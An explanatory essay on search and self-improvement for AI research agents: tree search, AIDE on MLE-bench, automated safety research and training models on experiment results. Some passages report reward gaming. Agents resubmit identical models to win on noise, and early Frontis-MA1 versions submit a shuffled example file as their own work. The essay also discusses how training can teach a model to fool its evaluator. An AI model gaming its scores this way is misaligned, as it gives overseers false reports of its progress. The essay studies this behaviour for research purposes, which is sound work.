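A good search should improve as its budget grows. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaZero-style search with a language model stopped improving. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on GSM8K and the Game of 24. Each move in the search was one line of a solution, and a value network estimated whether a partial solution would end in the right answer. Their replacement, ReSCALE, uses the Gumbel method with the same trained model and value network. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with budgets measured in generated text.

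| | GSM8K, small budget | GSM8K, medium | GSM8K, large | Game of 24, small budget | Game of 24, medium | Game of 24, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style search | 56.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 | 74.4 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| ReSCALE | 55.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 71.6 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

On GSM8K, the original search generated more than twice as much text at the large budget as at the medium budget, but its accuracy was 3 points lower. At the large budget, it did no better than best-of-32, which solved 53.4% with about a fifth of the text. Accuracy on the Game of 24 fell by only 1.4 points, close to the ordinary variation between settings, so GSM8K is better evidence of a decline.

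Ugadiarov and colleagues found that a few lines took most of the visits in the search trees behind wrong answers. The search chose the most visited line, so running more simulations strengthened an early preference and left better alternatives unexplored. ReSCALE instead divides its simulations by sequential halving. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, for example, it gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worse half. It then gives two simulations to each of the remaining four, drops half again, and gives four to each of the last two. In a separate test, ReSCALE scored 60.1% on GSM8K. Removing sequential halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

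Better allocation doesn't correct a misleading evaluator. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) guided several searches with a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. Over 23 sets of mathematics problems, best-of-8 solved 72.7%, compared with 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search and 71.9% for the best other tree search, although both tree searches generated much more text. At least one of the eight answers was right for 79.8% of problems, so the evaluator failed to pick an available correct answer on about 7% of them.

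The correlation between the evaluator's scores and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on kinds of problems the evaluator wasn't trained on. Best-of-n scores only complete solutions, while most tree searches also depend on the less reliable early scores.

### The gain from best-of-n with an imperfect evaluator

A simple model gives a sense of how much evaluator quality matters. Suppose a fast policy samples n independent proposals. Let q be a proposal's true quality and z the evaluator's score, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume that q and z together follow a normal distribution with correlation r. Then

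q = r·z + √(1 − r²)·e

where e is random noise that has nothing to do with z. Best-of-n keeps the proposal with the highest z. Choosing by z doesn't affect e, so e still averages 0 for the winner, and the winner's expected quality is

expected gain = r·M(n)

where M(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. M(8) is 1.42, so with r = 0.5 the best of eight is 0.71 standard deviations better than an average proposal. A perfect evaluator would gain more from only three proposals, since M(3) is 0.85.

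Increasing n from 8 to 100 raises M(n) from 1.42 to 2.51. At r = 0.5, that has the same effect as keeping n at 8 and improving the evaluator to r = 0.88. Sampling more proposals is usually easier than improving the evaluator, but each extra sample adds less than the one before.

For a judge that compares proposals in pairs, it is more natural to measure accuracy, the chance that the judge prefers the better of two random proposals. In this model, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have correlation r. Picture an arrow pointing in a random direction on a page. Its reading along one axis is the difference in score, and its reading along a second axis is the difference in quality. The angle θ between the axes satisfies cos θ = r. The judge is wrong when the two readings have opposite signs, which happens when the arrow falls in either of two wedges of angle θ. The chance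 of that is 2θ/2π, so

accuracy = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Pairwise accuracy | r | Gain from best of 8 | Gain from best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.47 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.15 | 2.03 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.35 | 2.38 |

The gains are in standard deviations of true quality. On these assumptions, even a judge that is right 60% of the time is useful if its errors are independent of quality. Only experiments can show how accurate judges are on real research proposals.

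These numbers come from a model, not from data. The correlations of 0.5 and 0.37 that Cinquin and colleagues measured aren't directly comparable with r, because they relate scores to whether an answer is right or wrong. They may also partly reflect differences between easy and hard problems, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same problem.

The riskiest assumption is that the evaluator is as reliable about its highest scores as about ordinary ones. Suppose 1 proposal in 100 is of average quality but worded so persuasively that the evaluator scores it above every normal proposal. The chance of drawing at least one such proposal is 8% with eight samples and 63% with 100. At r = 0.5, the expected gain is then 0.66 for best-of-8 and only 0.46 for best-of-100. The gain peaks between 20 and 25 samples and then falls. Extra search does harm here for a different reason than in ReSCALE,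 and no rule for dividing the budget would prevent it.

### Four tests for a research amplifier

The model also gives a rough formula for how much one full round of the loop improves the fast policy, when the amplifier is best-of-n:

gain per round ≈ f·d·r·M(n)

Here f is the share of the gap that training recovers, and d is the standard deviation of true quality among the model's proposals. If d = 2 points on the mathematics test, the evaluator has r = 0.5, the team picks the best of eight proposals and training recovers half the gap, one round adds about 0.7 points to the average proposal. If f, d or r is zero, the round adds nothing, however many proposals the model samples. The same quantities suggest four tests for any procedure that might replace search in research.

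1. Is there a real gap? On questions with known outcomes, the amplifier's choices should beat the fast policy's first answers by the measured results. They should also beat a cheap alternative such as best-of-8 that uses the same computing budget, which the tree searches of Cinquin and colleagues did not.
2. Can the model learn the gap? After training, the fast policy should make better choices without the amplifier, on problems it hasn't seen. An amplifier whose advantage comes from facts that only the experiment could reveal will fail this test, even if it is very useful in its own right.
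3. Do the evaluator's scores follow outcomes? Someone has to compare the scores with real results, including results from unfamiliar kinds of problem and for the proposals that scored highest. The comparison needs repeating after each round, because training on high-scoring proposals may also teach the model whatever fools the evaluator.
4. Does the variety survive training? Selection needs proposals that differ in quality. If repeated rounds of selection cut d in half, the next round gains half as much from the same evaluator and the same number of samples.

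## Can running experiments take the place of tree search?

A Go program can search because the rules determine who won. Some machine learning problems have a dataset and a score that serve almost as well, so a language model can write many candidate programs, run them and build on the ones that score well. The simplest systems of this kind leave the model unchanged, so they carry out the amplification step of expert iteration without the distillation step.

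### A tree made of programs

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine learning as a search for the program s with the highest score h(s). Each node of their tree is a complete Python script that trains a model and makes predictions, and each edge joins a script to a revision of it. The score comes from validation data, which are examples that the script keeps out of training so that it can check its predictions on them. AIDE (short for AI-Driven Exploration) repeats four steps:

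1. Choose a script to work on.
2. Ask a language model for a new version, with a short summary of the earlier attempts and their scores.
3. Run the new script.
4. Add it to the tree with its score or error message.

When the budget runs out, AIDE submits the script with the best validation score.

AIDE makes the choice in step 1 by a fixed rule. It first has the model produce several drafts, which are scripts written from scratch. If a script crashes, the model gets a limited number of attempts to repair it. Otherwise AIDE takes the best working script and asks the model for one change, such as a different training method, so that the new score shows what that change did.

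Most nodes in a Go search are unfinished games, so the search needs a value estimate for them. Every working AIDE node is a finished program with a measured score, so AIDE needs no value network. But its evaluations can be much slower. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, while a single AIDE script can take hours to train a model. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), a visual analysis of AIDE's behaviour, used runs of only 30 scripts.

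Suppose the task is to recognise plant diseases in photographs, a script's score is the percentage of photographs it labels correctly, and there is time for eight scripts. These numbers are invented, and AIDE has no access to the last column.

| Script | Revises | What the model did | Validation score | Hidden test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Draft: decision trees using colours | 80 | 79 |
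| 2 | | Draft: neural network | crashed | |
| 3 | | Draft: match to the most similar photograph | 71 | 72 |
| 4 | 2 | Repaired the crash | 78 | 79 |
| 5 | 1 | Added leaf texture | 84 | 80 |
| 6 | 5 | Averaged several models | 83 | 82 |
| 7 | 5 | Removed doubtful labels | 81 | 81 |
| 8 | 5 | Grew deeper trees | 79 | 78 |

After the repair, script 1 has the best score, so AIDE improves it and gets script 5, which scores 84. It then revises script 5 three times, because none of the revisions scores higher. It submits script 5, which gets 80 on the hidden test, one point more than the first draft.

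AIDE keeps the solution with the highest validation score, so its final validation score can't be lower than that of its first draft. This resembles the guarantee from the policy improvement theorem, but it covers only the validation score. AIDE also never returned to the neural network, which was behind the decision trees when AIDE made its choice but might have overtaken them after three or four revisions.

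### AIDE on MLE-bench

MLE-bench, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. An agent gets the training data and submits predictions for a hidden test set. The agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score ranks high enough among those of the people who entered the original competition.

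On MLE-bench Lite, the easier part of the benchmark, OpenAI's o1-preview model earned medals in 7.6% of competitions by itself and in 36.4% with AIDE. Its share of valid submissions rose from 63.6% to 92.4%, so part of the gain came from getting code to run. But the medal rate among valid submissions also rose, from about 12% to 39%. Across all 75 competitions, AIDE with GPT-4o earned medals in 8.7%, while OpenHands, a general coding agent, earned them in 4.4% with the same model.

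Running experiments clearly produced better results than the model's first answer. But we can't tell from these results how much the tree search contributed, because AIDE also let the model see its errors, fix them and keep working for up to 24 hours.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested AIDE with o1-preview on seven AI research tasks called RE-Bench. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE's average score passed that of human experts within the first six hours, but the experts later caught up. On a task to speed up low-level code, AIDE found a better solution than any of nine experts managed in 64 hours. On a task to build an agent for programming problems, it kept making small patches and never found a new strategy. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the greedy rule led it into dead ends, but the comparison included no other rule.

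### How much does the search rule matter?

After the eight scripts in the table, three common rules would each choose a different script to revise next. A chain always takes the latest, script 8. A greedy rule takes the best, script 5. The third rule, UCB1 (for upper confidence bound), gives each script a bonus if the search has rarely built on it, like the second term of the Hex formula. In one version, it takes the script n with the highest value of

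R(n) = rank(n)/(V − 1) + 0.75·√(ln(V + 1)/(C(n) + 1))

V is the number of scripts in the tree, and C(n) is the number of direct revisions of script n. rank(n) is the number of scripts that score lower than the best of script n and its descendants. V is 7, not counting the crashed script. Script 5 gets 1 + 0.54 = 1.54, because its three revisions have reduced its bonus. Script 6 gets 0.83 + 1.08 = 1.91, the highest value, so UCB1 selects it next.

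*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) compared greedy search, Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary search on MLE-bench Lite. It also varied the operators, which are the instructions the system uses to ask the model to draft, repair or improve a script. The best combination raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%, and the paper concludes that the search rule and the operators have to suit each other. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), the more advanced searches added very little in these experiments when the system kept AIDE's own operators.

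A better model doesn't necessarily help either, if the operators limit it. *MARS* (2026) reports medal rates for AIDE of 15.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a difference within the margin of error.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran a more tightly controlled comparison, giving every method the same model (GLM 5.2), the same 29 MLE-bench competitions and 24 hours on one GPU. Each node was a full session of up to six hours, in which a coding agent could look at the data, run code and fix it before submitting. The chain, greedy and UCB1 rules let later sessions study earlier solutions, while best-of-n started every session from scratch.

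The average submission beat between 64.2% and 66.9% of human entries across these four methods. The largest gap, between UCB1 and best-of-n, was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. The methods could still differ by a few points, but a large difference is unlikely.

*FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks and reports that a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent, with both doing much better than the rest. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks where many possible changes helped, while broader search tended to do better where few did. An agent that explored more widely once its progress stalled beat all six, but the idea for it came from the same benchmark, so it needs to be tested on new tasks.

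### Search, extra time or the agent's own planning

Brilliantov and colleagues found that the model's working environment had the largest effect of anything they measured. In one version, the model received a description of the data and had to reply with a finished script. The surrounding program then ran the script and sent back any errors. In the other version, the model could open files and run commands itself. Strong models improved greatly with this direct access, and even the weaker Gemma 4 improved.

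They then removed the tree. Their agent, Malena, worked in one continuous 24-hour session and chose for itself what to try next. It earned medals in 59.4% of competitions, 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more than best-of-n or any of the three search rules.

Session logs show that Malena usually built one general pipeline and spent the rest of the session testing changes to it, reusing trained models and data-handling code. Early on, it changed all parts of the pipeline. Later, it concentrated on raising the score, for example by combining several models. AIDE's fixed rule does something similar in a cruder way, so Malena seems to carry out the search as part of its own planning.

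Scores also depended on how long the agents ran. They rose quickly in the first few hours and levelled off after five to ten, with occasional jumps later. In a separate test with another model, agents given different total time budgets had different scores even at the same hour. They seem to have planned around the deadline.

Weaker models may still need an outside program to organise the search. With Gemma 4, best-of-n beat the single session by 4 percentile points, though the single session won more medals. For strong models, most of the gain seems to come from running code and reading the results, some from extra time, and little from the rule that selects the next node.

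### The selection gap

In the plant example, AIDE submitted script 5, although script 6 scored two points higher on the hidden test. That difference is the selection gap, which is the best hidden-test score among all candidates minus the hidden-test score of the one the search chose.

Some of the difference between scripts' validation scores is due to chance. With 1,000 validation photographs, a script whose true accuracy is 84% gets measured scores that typically vary by about 1.2 points, so a one-point lead for script 5 is very weak evidence that it is better. The problem grows with the number of candidates. If 30 scripts were all equally good and their errors were independent, the one with the highest score would still appear, on average, about 2.4 points better than it was.

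Brilliantov and colleagues measured the gap in percentile points, where a submission's percentile is the percentage of human entries that it beats:

| Method (24 hours) | Submission chosen by validation score | Best submission in the run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

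Best-of-n found solutions as good as the long session's but was much worse at picking them out. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this is because each independent session made its own split between training and validation data, so the scores weren't comparable, while a single session can use one split throughout. The true gaps are probably somewhat smaller, because the best hidden-test score in a run is partly due to luck.

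The gap between the best available submission and the chosen one was hard to close. In a 12-hour test, giving all the independent sessions the same starting script and validation method cut the gap from 5.4 points to 2.0. But the best available submission's score also fell, from 68.0 to 63.3, and the chosen one scored slightly worse than before. Running three long sessions at once on 14 of the competitions raised the best submission's score by 2.5 points but the chosen one's by only 1.3.

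*AIRA₂* (2026) describes how choosing by validation score can make results worse as a search gets longer. Its remedy includes a consistent evaluation that stays hidden from the agent. The resulting system reached the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours and the 83.1st after 72, so tripling the time gained only 1.6 points, but the score didn't fall. The system also uses more GPUs and more capable agents, so these results can't be attributed to the evaluation alone.

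### When the problem has no ready-made score

Kaggle supplies the question, the data and the measure of success. The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, attempts a whole small research project, from the idea to the written paper. Its first version modified templates, which were experiment code that people had prepared for each topic. The second version writes its own code without templates and explores a tree of experiments much as AIDE does, with drafts, repairs and improvements.

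Dropping the template widens the choice of problems but removes the fixed score. A language model therefore helps decide which experiment to extend by looking at the measurements, how training progressed, and the plots. The experiments still produce real numbers, but deciding which ones matter now depends partly on the model's judgment. A higher number isn't always a better result, because clearly showing that an idea fails can be more valuable than a half-point gain.

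NatureBench asks an agent to match or beat the result of a recent paper from the Nature family of journals, on that paper's own test. In eight-hour runs, Malena beat the published result on 21.7% of 40 tasks with GLM 5.2 and on 26.7% with Kimi K3. These figures include some luck, because agents could check their score as often as they liked and the best score from each run was counted. The original researchers had also already found a question worth asking and a way to measure the answer.

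### Automated researchers and safety benchmarks

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied this kind of search to AI safety in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In work for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise).

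For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the outcome and posted the score for all five to see. The agents could extend one another's code, so the leaderboard worked somewhat like AIDE's tree.

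The program scored each new method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 10% of the gaps would get 25%, and one that made no progress on at least one benchmark would get zero. This discouraged agents from improving one test at the expense of another. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

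Scores rose on all ten behaviours. The leading method also beat the untrained model every time on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. After an average of 6.4 hours of search, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the ideas covered. On three of the seven, no human idea both made progress on every benchmark and passed the check on general abilities.

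But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from about 150. That selection alone could produce a large lead, because there were only about four human ideas per behaviour. If human and AI ideas had the same average quality and spread, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. So the comparison shows what running many experiments can do, but it is only weak evidence about whether Claude's first idea is better than a researcher's.

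Another experiment bears more directly on judgment. Thirty runs started from a human idea, and in another thirty the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. The model may be as good as the researchers at choosing where to start, or the starting point may hardly matter when each attempt takes half an hour and the agent is free to abandon it.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a higher score by chance, which exploits the same noise that contributes to the selection gap. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard.

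Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten behaviours in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% isn't an independent check, because here the agent was optimising its score on the same kind of conversation.

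### Applying the four tests

Measured experiments improve on a model's first answer. On Kaggle problems, the single long session also beat best-of-n by 5.1 percentile points (confidence interval 1.3 to 9.0) when each had 24 hours. The safety study had no best-of-n control, so nobody knows how 150 unrelated proposals would have done there. These gains depend on experiments that take little time and compute. The team with one GPU, whose experiments each take a week, would need almost three years to try 150 methods.

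None of these comparisons tests whether a model can learn to close the gap, which would require training it on such runs. The agents kept notes and leaderboards during a run, but the model's parameters stayed the same, so its instinct about the next problem did not improve.

The evaluators mostly tracked real outcomes, but only for what they measured. In the safety study, the check on general abilities could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Every method still passed the check, so the leaderboard did not show these drops.

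The agents' methods became less varied even without any training. On sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach, and on power seeking 95% did. Neither Chen and colleagues nor *FML-bench* found that more varied ideas went with better results, so this did no obvious harm. But when Chen and colleagues made two agents propose only methods that a language-model judge rated as novel, the scores matched or beat those of ordinary runs. On the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy, so the usual approach was not always the best one available.

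## Does training on experiment results improve a model's choice of experiments?

In 2026, several groups trained models on the results of experiments like these, and the models scored higher on competitions left out of the training data. Most of these gains combine better coding with better choices of experiments. Only one project held the coding fixed and trained only the choice of experiments, and its model gained about five points on a 100-point scale.

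### How a run becomes training data

A run on one Kaggle competition can last 12 hours and include many bad decisions. Training on the whole run would teach the model to repeat them, so developers have to decide which runs to keep, where to cut them and what the model should learn to write.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, trained a model on long stretches of whole working sessions. They started from runs by stronger models and kept a competition run only if its best submission beat roughly 40% of the human entries. If later submissions were on average more than 5% worse than the best one, they cut the run shortly after its best point.

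Suppose four submissions in a row beat 30%, 70%, 60% and 50% of entries. The last two average 55%, which is 21% below the peak of 70%, so the cut comes soon after the second submission. If the last two had beaten 69% and 68%, the drop would be only 2%, and the later work would be kept. Failures before the peak are also kept, because recovering from them is part of the skill. The model learns to produce the reasoning, code and commands in these sessions, but not the computer's replies.

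In *Frontis-MA1*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) broke runs into single steps: writing a program from scratch, improving it, repairing it or merging two programs. For each task, stronger models wrote many programs, and the team ran them all and kept at most four. In the longer searches, an improvement counted only if it beat the program it revised and scored well enough for a medal. Another language model then removed steps that had contributed nothing to the final program. Of the 26,259 examples, 74% are first drafts and 17% are repairs. Only 9% are improvements or mergers, so the data contain few examples of deciding what to change in a working program, which is the step closest to research judgment.

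In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write only the next idea. When a coding agent stops making progress, the small model reads the log and replies with an assessment, one action to take and a reason. The coding agent, whose parameters never change, carries out the action.

| | Frontis-MA1 | MLExpert | MLE-Ideator |
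|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3-8B |
| Main teacher | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5.2 | none |
| Target | programs and revisions | whole sessions | the next idea |
| Test | 22 competitions | the same 22 | 51 competitions |
| Score before training | medals in 39.4% | medals in 37.9% | 53.2 out of 100 |
| Score after training | medals in 60.6% | medals in 72.7% | 58.4 out of 100 |

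The before-and-after comparison is fair within each column because the surrounding program stayed the same. The columns aren't comparable with each other because Frontis-MA1 had a much weaker GPU than MLExpert, and MLE-Ideator had one hour per competition instead of 12.

### Better code or better choices?

The *Frontis-MA1* team ran each of the 22 competitions three times, for 66 runs in all. Training raised the number of medals from 26 to 40 and the number of valid submissions from 59 to 65. The six additional valid submissions can therefore explain at most about six of the 14 extra medals. The rest came from better programs, but a program can be better because of cleaner code as well as a better idea.

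The MLExpert results are more detailed because Du and colleagues measured each training stage. Training on general coding and tool use raised the medal rate from 37.9% to 47.0%, but that gain probably has little to do with choosing experiments. Training the model to copy stronger models' engineering runs raised the rate to 62.1%, and reinforcement learning on its own experiments raised it to 72.7%.

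In the last stage, each experiment's result determined one reward for everything the model had written since the previous result:

- a crash caused by the model: −1
- no submission that could be scored: −0.6
- a valid submission below medal level: −0.4
- a bronze or silver medal: 1
- a gold medal: 2

The reward for a valid submission also rose by 0.2 if its score beat the previous one and fell by 0.2 if its score was worse.

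This reward depends more on how good the current solution is than on whether the latest choice was wise. A change that makes a gold-medal solution slightly worse still earns 1.8, so training makes such changes more likely. A clever change that improves a poor solution, but not enough to win a medal, earns −0.2, so training discourages it. Without the 0.2 adjustment, the medal rate was 66.7% instead of 72.7%. That gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

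The best hint of improved judgment in MLExpert comes from a competition on identifying birds from recordings. The model began with similarly weak solutions before and after reinforcement learning, scoring 0.60 and 0.58 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect answer gets 1. Twelve hours later, the version without reinforcement learning had reached 0.88 and the version with it had reached 0.964. Better decisions about what to try next would produce this pattern, but this is a single competition that Du and colleagues chose to illustrate their method.

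A test could separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at carrying them out by swapping in the trained model only to choose from a fixed list, while one unchanged coding agent ran its choices. Neither the Frontis-MA1 nor the MLExpert results include such a test. The *Frontis-MA1* paper acknowledges that its system is better at optimising solutions than at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, because it learns mainly from the scores of finished programs.

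### Stronger teachers and single rounds

Expert iteration requires the amplifier to be built from the model it trains. In Frontis-MA1 and MLExpert, most demonstrations came from other, stronger models, so training on them is ordinary distillation. The Frontis-MA1 data include 651 programs by Qwen3-30B, a smaller model the team also trained, but even for that model, only 2.5% of the examples were its own.

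Still, the student can outperform its teacher. GLM-4.7, which wrote most of the Frontis-MA1 examples, won medals in 51.5% of competitions, compared with 60.6% for the trained student under the same conditions. One reason is that the student trained on only the GLM-4.7 programs that scored best when run. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the student wrote 16 attempts at a time, a program scored them, and training strongly favoured the best.

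That stage needs no teacher and repeats a small loop of trying, scoring and updating. It also led early versions of Frontis-MA1, especially the smaller ones, to cheat on hard tasks by shuffling the example submission and handing it in as their own. The team had another language model check each program for such tricks before running it.

Unlike the Hex experiments, none of the three projects reports a second round of the larger loop. The Frontis-MA1 team put its trained model inside a search, and the search worked better, but the team didn't train on what that search found. These results therefore can't show whether gains would continue, shrink or reverse over several rounds.

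*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from the Agents-A1 team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is further from bootstrapping. Its 35-billion-parameter agent learned from runs in several fields, including searches through competition solutions, and then from teacher models specialised in particular fields. Its main results cover web search, science and following instructions, so they are little evidence of whether training improves the choice of experiments.

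### Training only the next idea

Zhang and colleagues come closest to training judgment alone. They collected 1,000 moments when a coding agent had asked for help during ten competitions. For each, their model proposed eight ideas, and the coding agent tried to carry out each idea in a single step. An idea received a reward of 1 if the score improved and 0 if it didn't or if the code failed. A badly formatted answer received −1. The situations came from runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, but no stronger model supplied the answers.

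Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the coding on the 51 competitions kept for testing. It scored 50.6 alone, 53.2 with ideas from the untrained small model and 58.4 with ideas from the trained one. Ideas from another copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 58.5, so the trained small model roughly matched a much larger one. The coder was the same throughout, so the 5.2-point gain from training must come from the ideas. Training the small model also raised a weaker coder's score, from 25.2 to 29.8.

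However, good advice is hard to distinguish from encouragement to keep working. On 22 easier competitions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 69.7 alone, 80.1 with specific ideas from its copy, and 75.0 when those ideas were replaced by one fixed sentence telling it to keep improving the solution. About half of the benefit therefore came from not stopping early. Zhang and colleagues ran this control only for the untrained adviser, so part of the small model's gain might also come from not stopping early. They also give no margins of error.

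The model also proposed a different mix of ideas after training. Suggestions for better input features rose from 13.4% to 20.9% of the total, and suggestions about the training process fell from 32.4% to 27.5%. Across all the advisers, feature ideas improved the score 65% of the time and training-process ideas 51%. If each kind of idea kept its usual success rate, the whole shift would raise the overall success rate by only a little more than one percentage point. So either the model also learned to pick better ideas within each kind, or much of its gain came from something else.

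This reward is a poor way to train judgment because it counts any improvement as 1, however small. For the team with one GPU, the filter has a higher expected gain than the longer run, but its expected reward is 0.3 and the longer run's is almost 1. The survey earns no reward, although it is the best first experiment when the team has two weeks. A model trained this way would learn to recommend safe, small improvements.

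### Predicting a result before running the experiment

A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Predicting results is also a more direct test of a model's judgment than winning medals, because it involves no coding. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, language models picked the better of two ideas or solutions more often than chance.

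The question put to the model needs careful wording. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model the full setup, the proposed change and, where available, earlier experiments from the same project. The model must state the median gain it expects from this one run, not the best case. It is told not to guess from the order or labels of the experiments, which could leak the answer.

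Accurate predictions can still be useless for choosing between experiments. In the plant disease example, a model that predicted a hidden test score of 80 for all seven working scripts would be wrong by only 2.1 points on average, but its predictions wouldn't help choose which script to submit. Similarly, *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what happens when a program runs, and finds that statistics about the task alone already predict many validation scores. The trained model did better than those statistics and better than much larger models that were only given instructions. It was weakest at predicting which programs would run out of time.

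Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how well models rank untried changes within one research environment, a task closer to choosing experiments. Giving the models knowledge from earlier experiments in that environment raised the rank correlation between predicted and real results by 0.27. Across 13 models, such knowledge could improve the ranking more than switching models or reasoning for longer did. In the best-of-n model, the expected gain is r·M(n). If we treat rank correlation as r, which is only approximately right, an increase of 0.27 would raise the expected quality of the proposal chosen from eight by about 0.38 standard deviations.

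This gain came from giving the models information, without changing their parameters. Wang and colleagues present the gain as a reason to collect experimental data for later training.

No predictor can be perfect, because the same experiment gives different results each time it is run. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds and estimated that even an ideal forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211 on their scale.

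### The arithmetic of feedback

If a game of Go lasts about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero's first run used roughly 1.6 trillion simulations. Games are a fairer comparison with experiments than simulations are, because every game ends in a real result, while a simulation ends in the network's own estimate of who is winning.

| Source of results | Number of results | Time | Results per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
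| AlphaGo Zero's first run | 4.9 million games | 72 hours | 68,000 |
| MLE-Ideator's training, on 128 GPUs | up to 8,000 ideas | 52 hours | 150 |
| A Frontis-MA1 search on one GPU | about 46 programs | 12 hours | 4 |
| The team with one GPU | 1 experiment | 1 week | 0.006 |

AlphaGo Zero produced as many results in seven minutes as Zhang and colleagues obtained in their whole training run. The team with one GPU would need about 150 years to obtain 8,000 results.

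Checking progress also takes much longer than in Go. One full test of MLExpert takes 66 runs of up to 12 hours each, or as much as 33 days on a single GPU, and the medal rate still has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. A developer who tested each new version before letting it generate data, as Silver and colleagues did, could detect only large improvements.

Most experiments also give disappointing results. In a search with Frontis-MA1, only 4.7% of the proposed improvements set a new best score. Choosing more carefully which programs to build on, and showing the model shorter, more relevant notes on earlier attempts, raised this to 9.4% with no further training. Much of what looks like poor judgment may therefore be due to the information the model is given.

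Zhang and colleagues suggest training a model to estimate an idea's effect without testing it. These estimates could take the place of the simulations, which would remove the main bottleneck in their method. A similar approach worked well in Go, where AlphaGo Zero constantly corrected its estimates against finished games. A research predictor would also need a steady supply of real results to correct its estimates, especially for the unusual ideas that it rates most highly.

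### Scarce feedback or too few experiments?

Human researchers face the same shortage, and Olah says this is why taste develops slowly. In a similar argument, judgment is like a network learning from examples, and some decisions provide far more examples than others. A researcher may find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but only after months whether the project was a good idea. The researcher should therefore get better at designing experiments much faster than at choosing problems.

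A researcher can learn more from each result by writing down a prediction beforehand and, if it was wrong, working out why. They can also learn from other people's experience by guessing what a mentor will advise before asking, or by predicting a paper's results before reading them. Papers are a skewed sample, though, because they mostly report what worked.

MLExpert's training has a similar structure. Runs from stronger models take the place of a mentor, and they added 15 points to the medal rate. The model's own experiments added another 11. Most human careers are too short for a researcher to learn much from their own experiments alone. A model has an advantage because every copy can learn from the experiments of all the others.

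A related view, which gives more weight to the number of experiments, treats research as exploration and judgment as a set of rules of thumb for finding informative experiments. The learner acquires these rules by seeing results, so judgment should improve with the number of experiments and with how much the learner gets from each. Reading every textbook gives only a one-time improvement. The rules also go out of date, because each discovery moves the field away from the conditions in which the learner acquired them.

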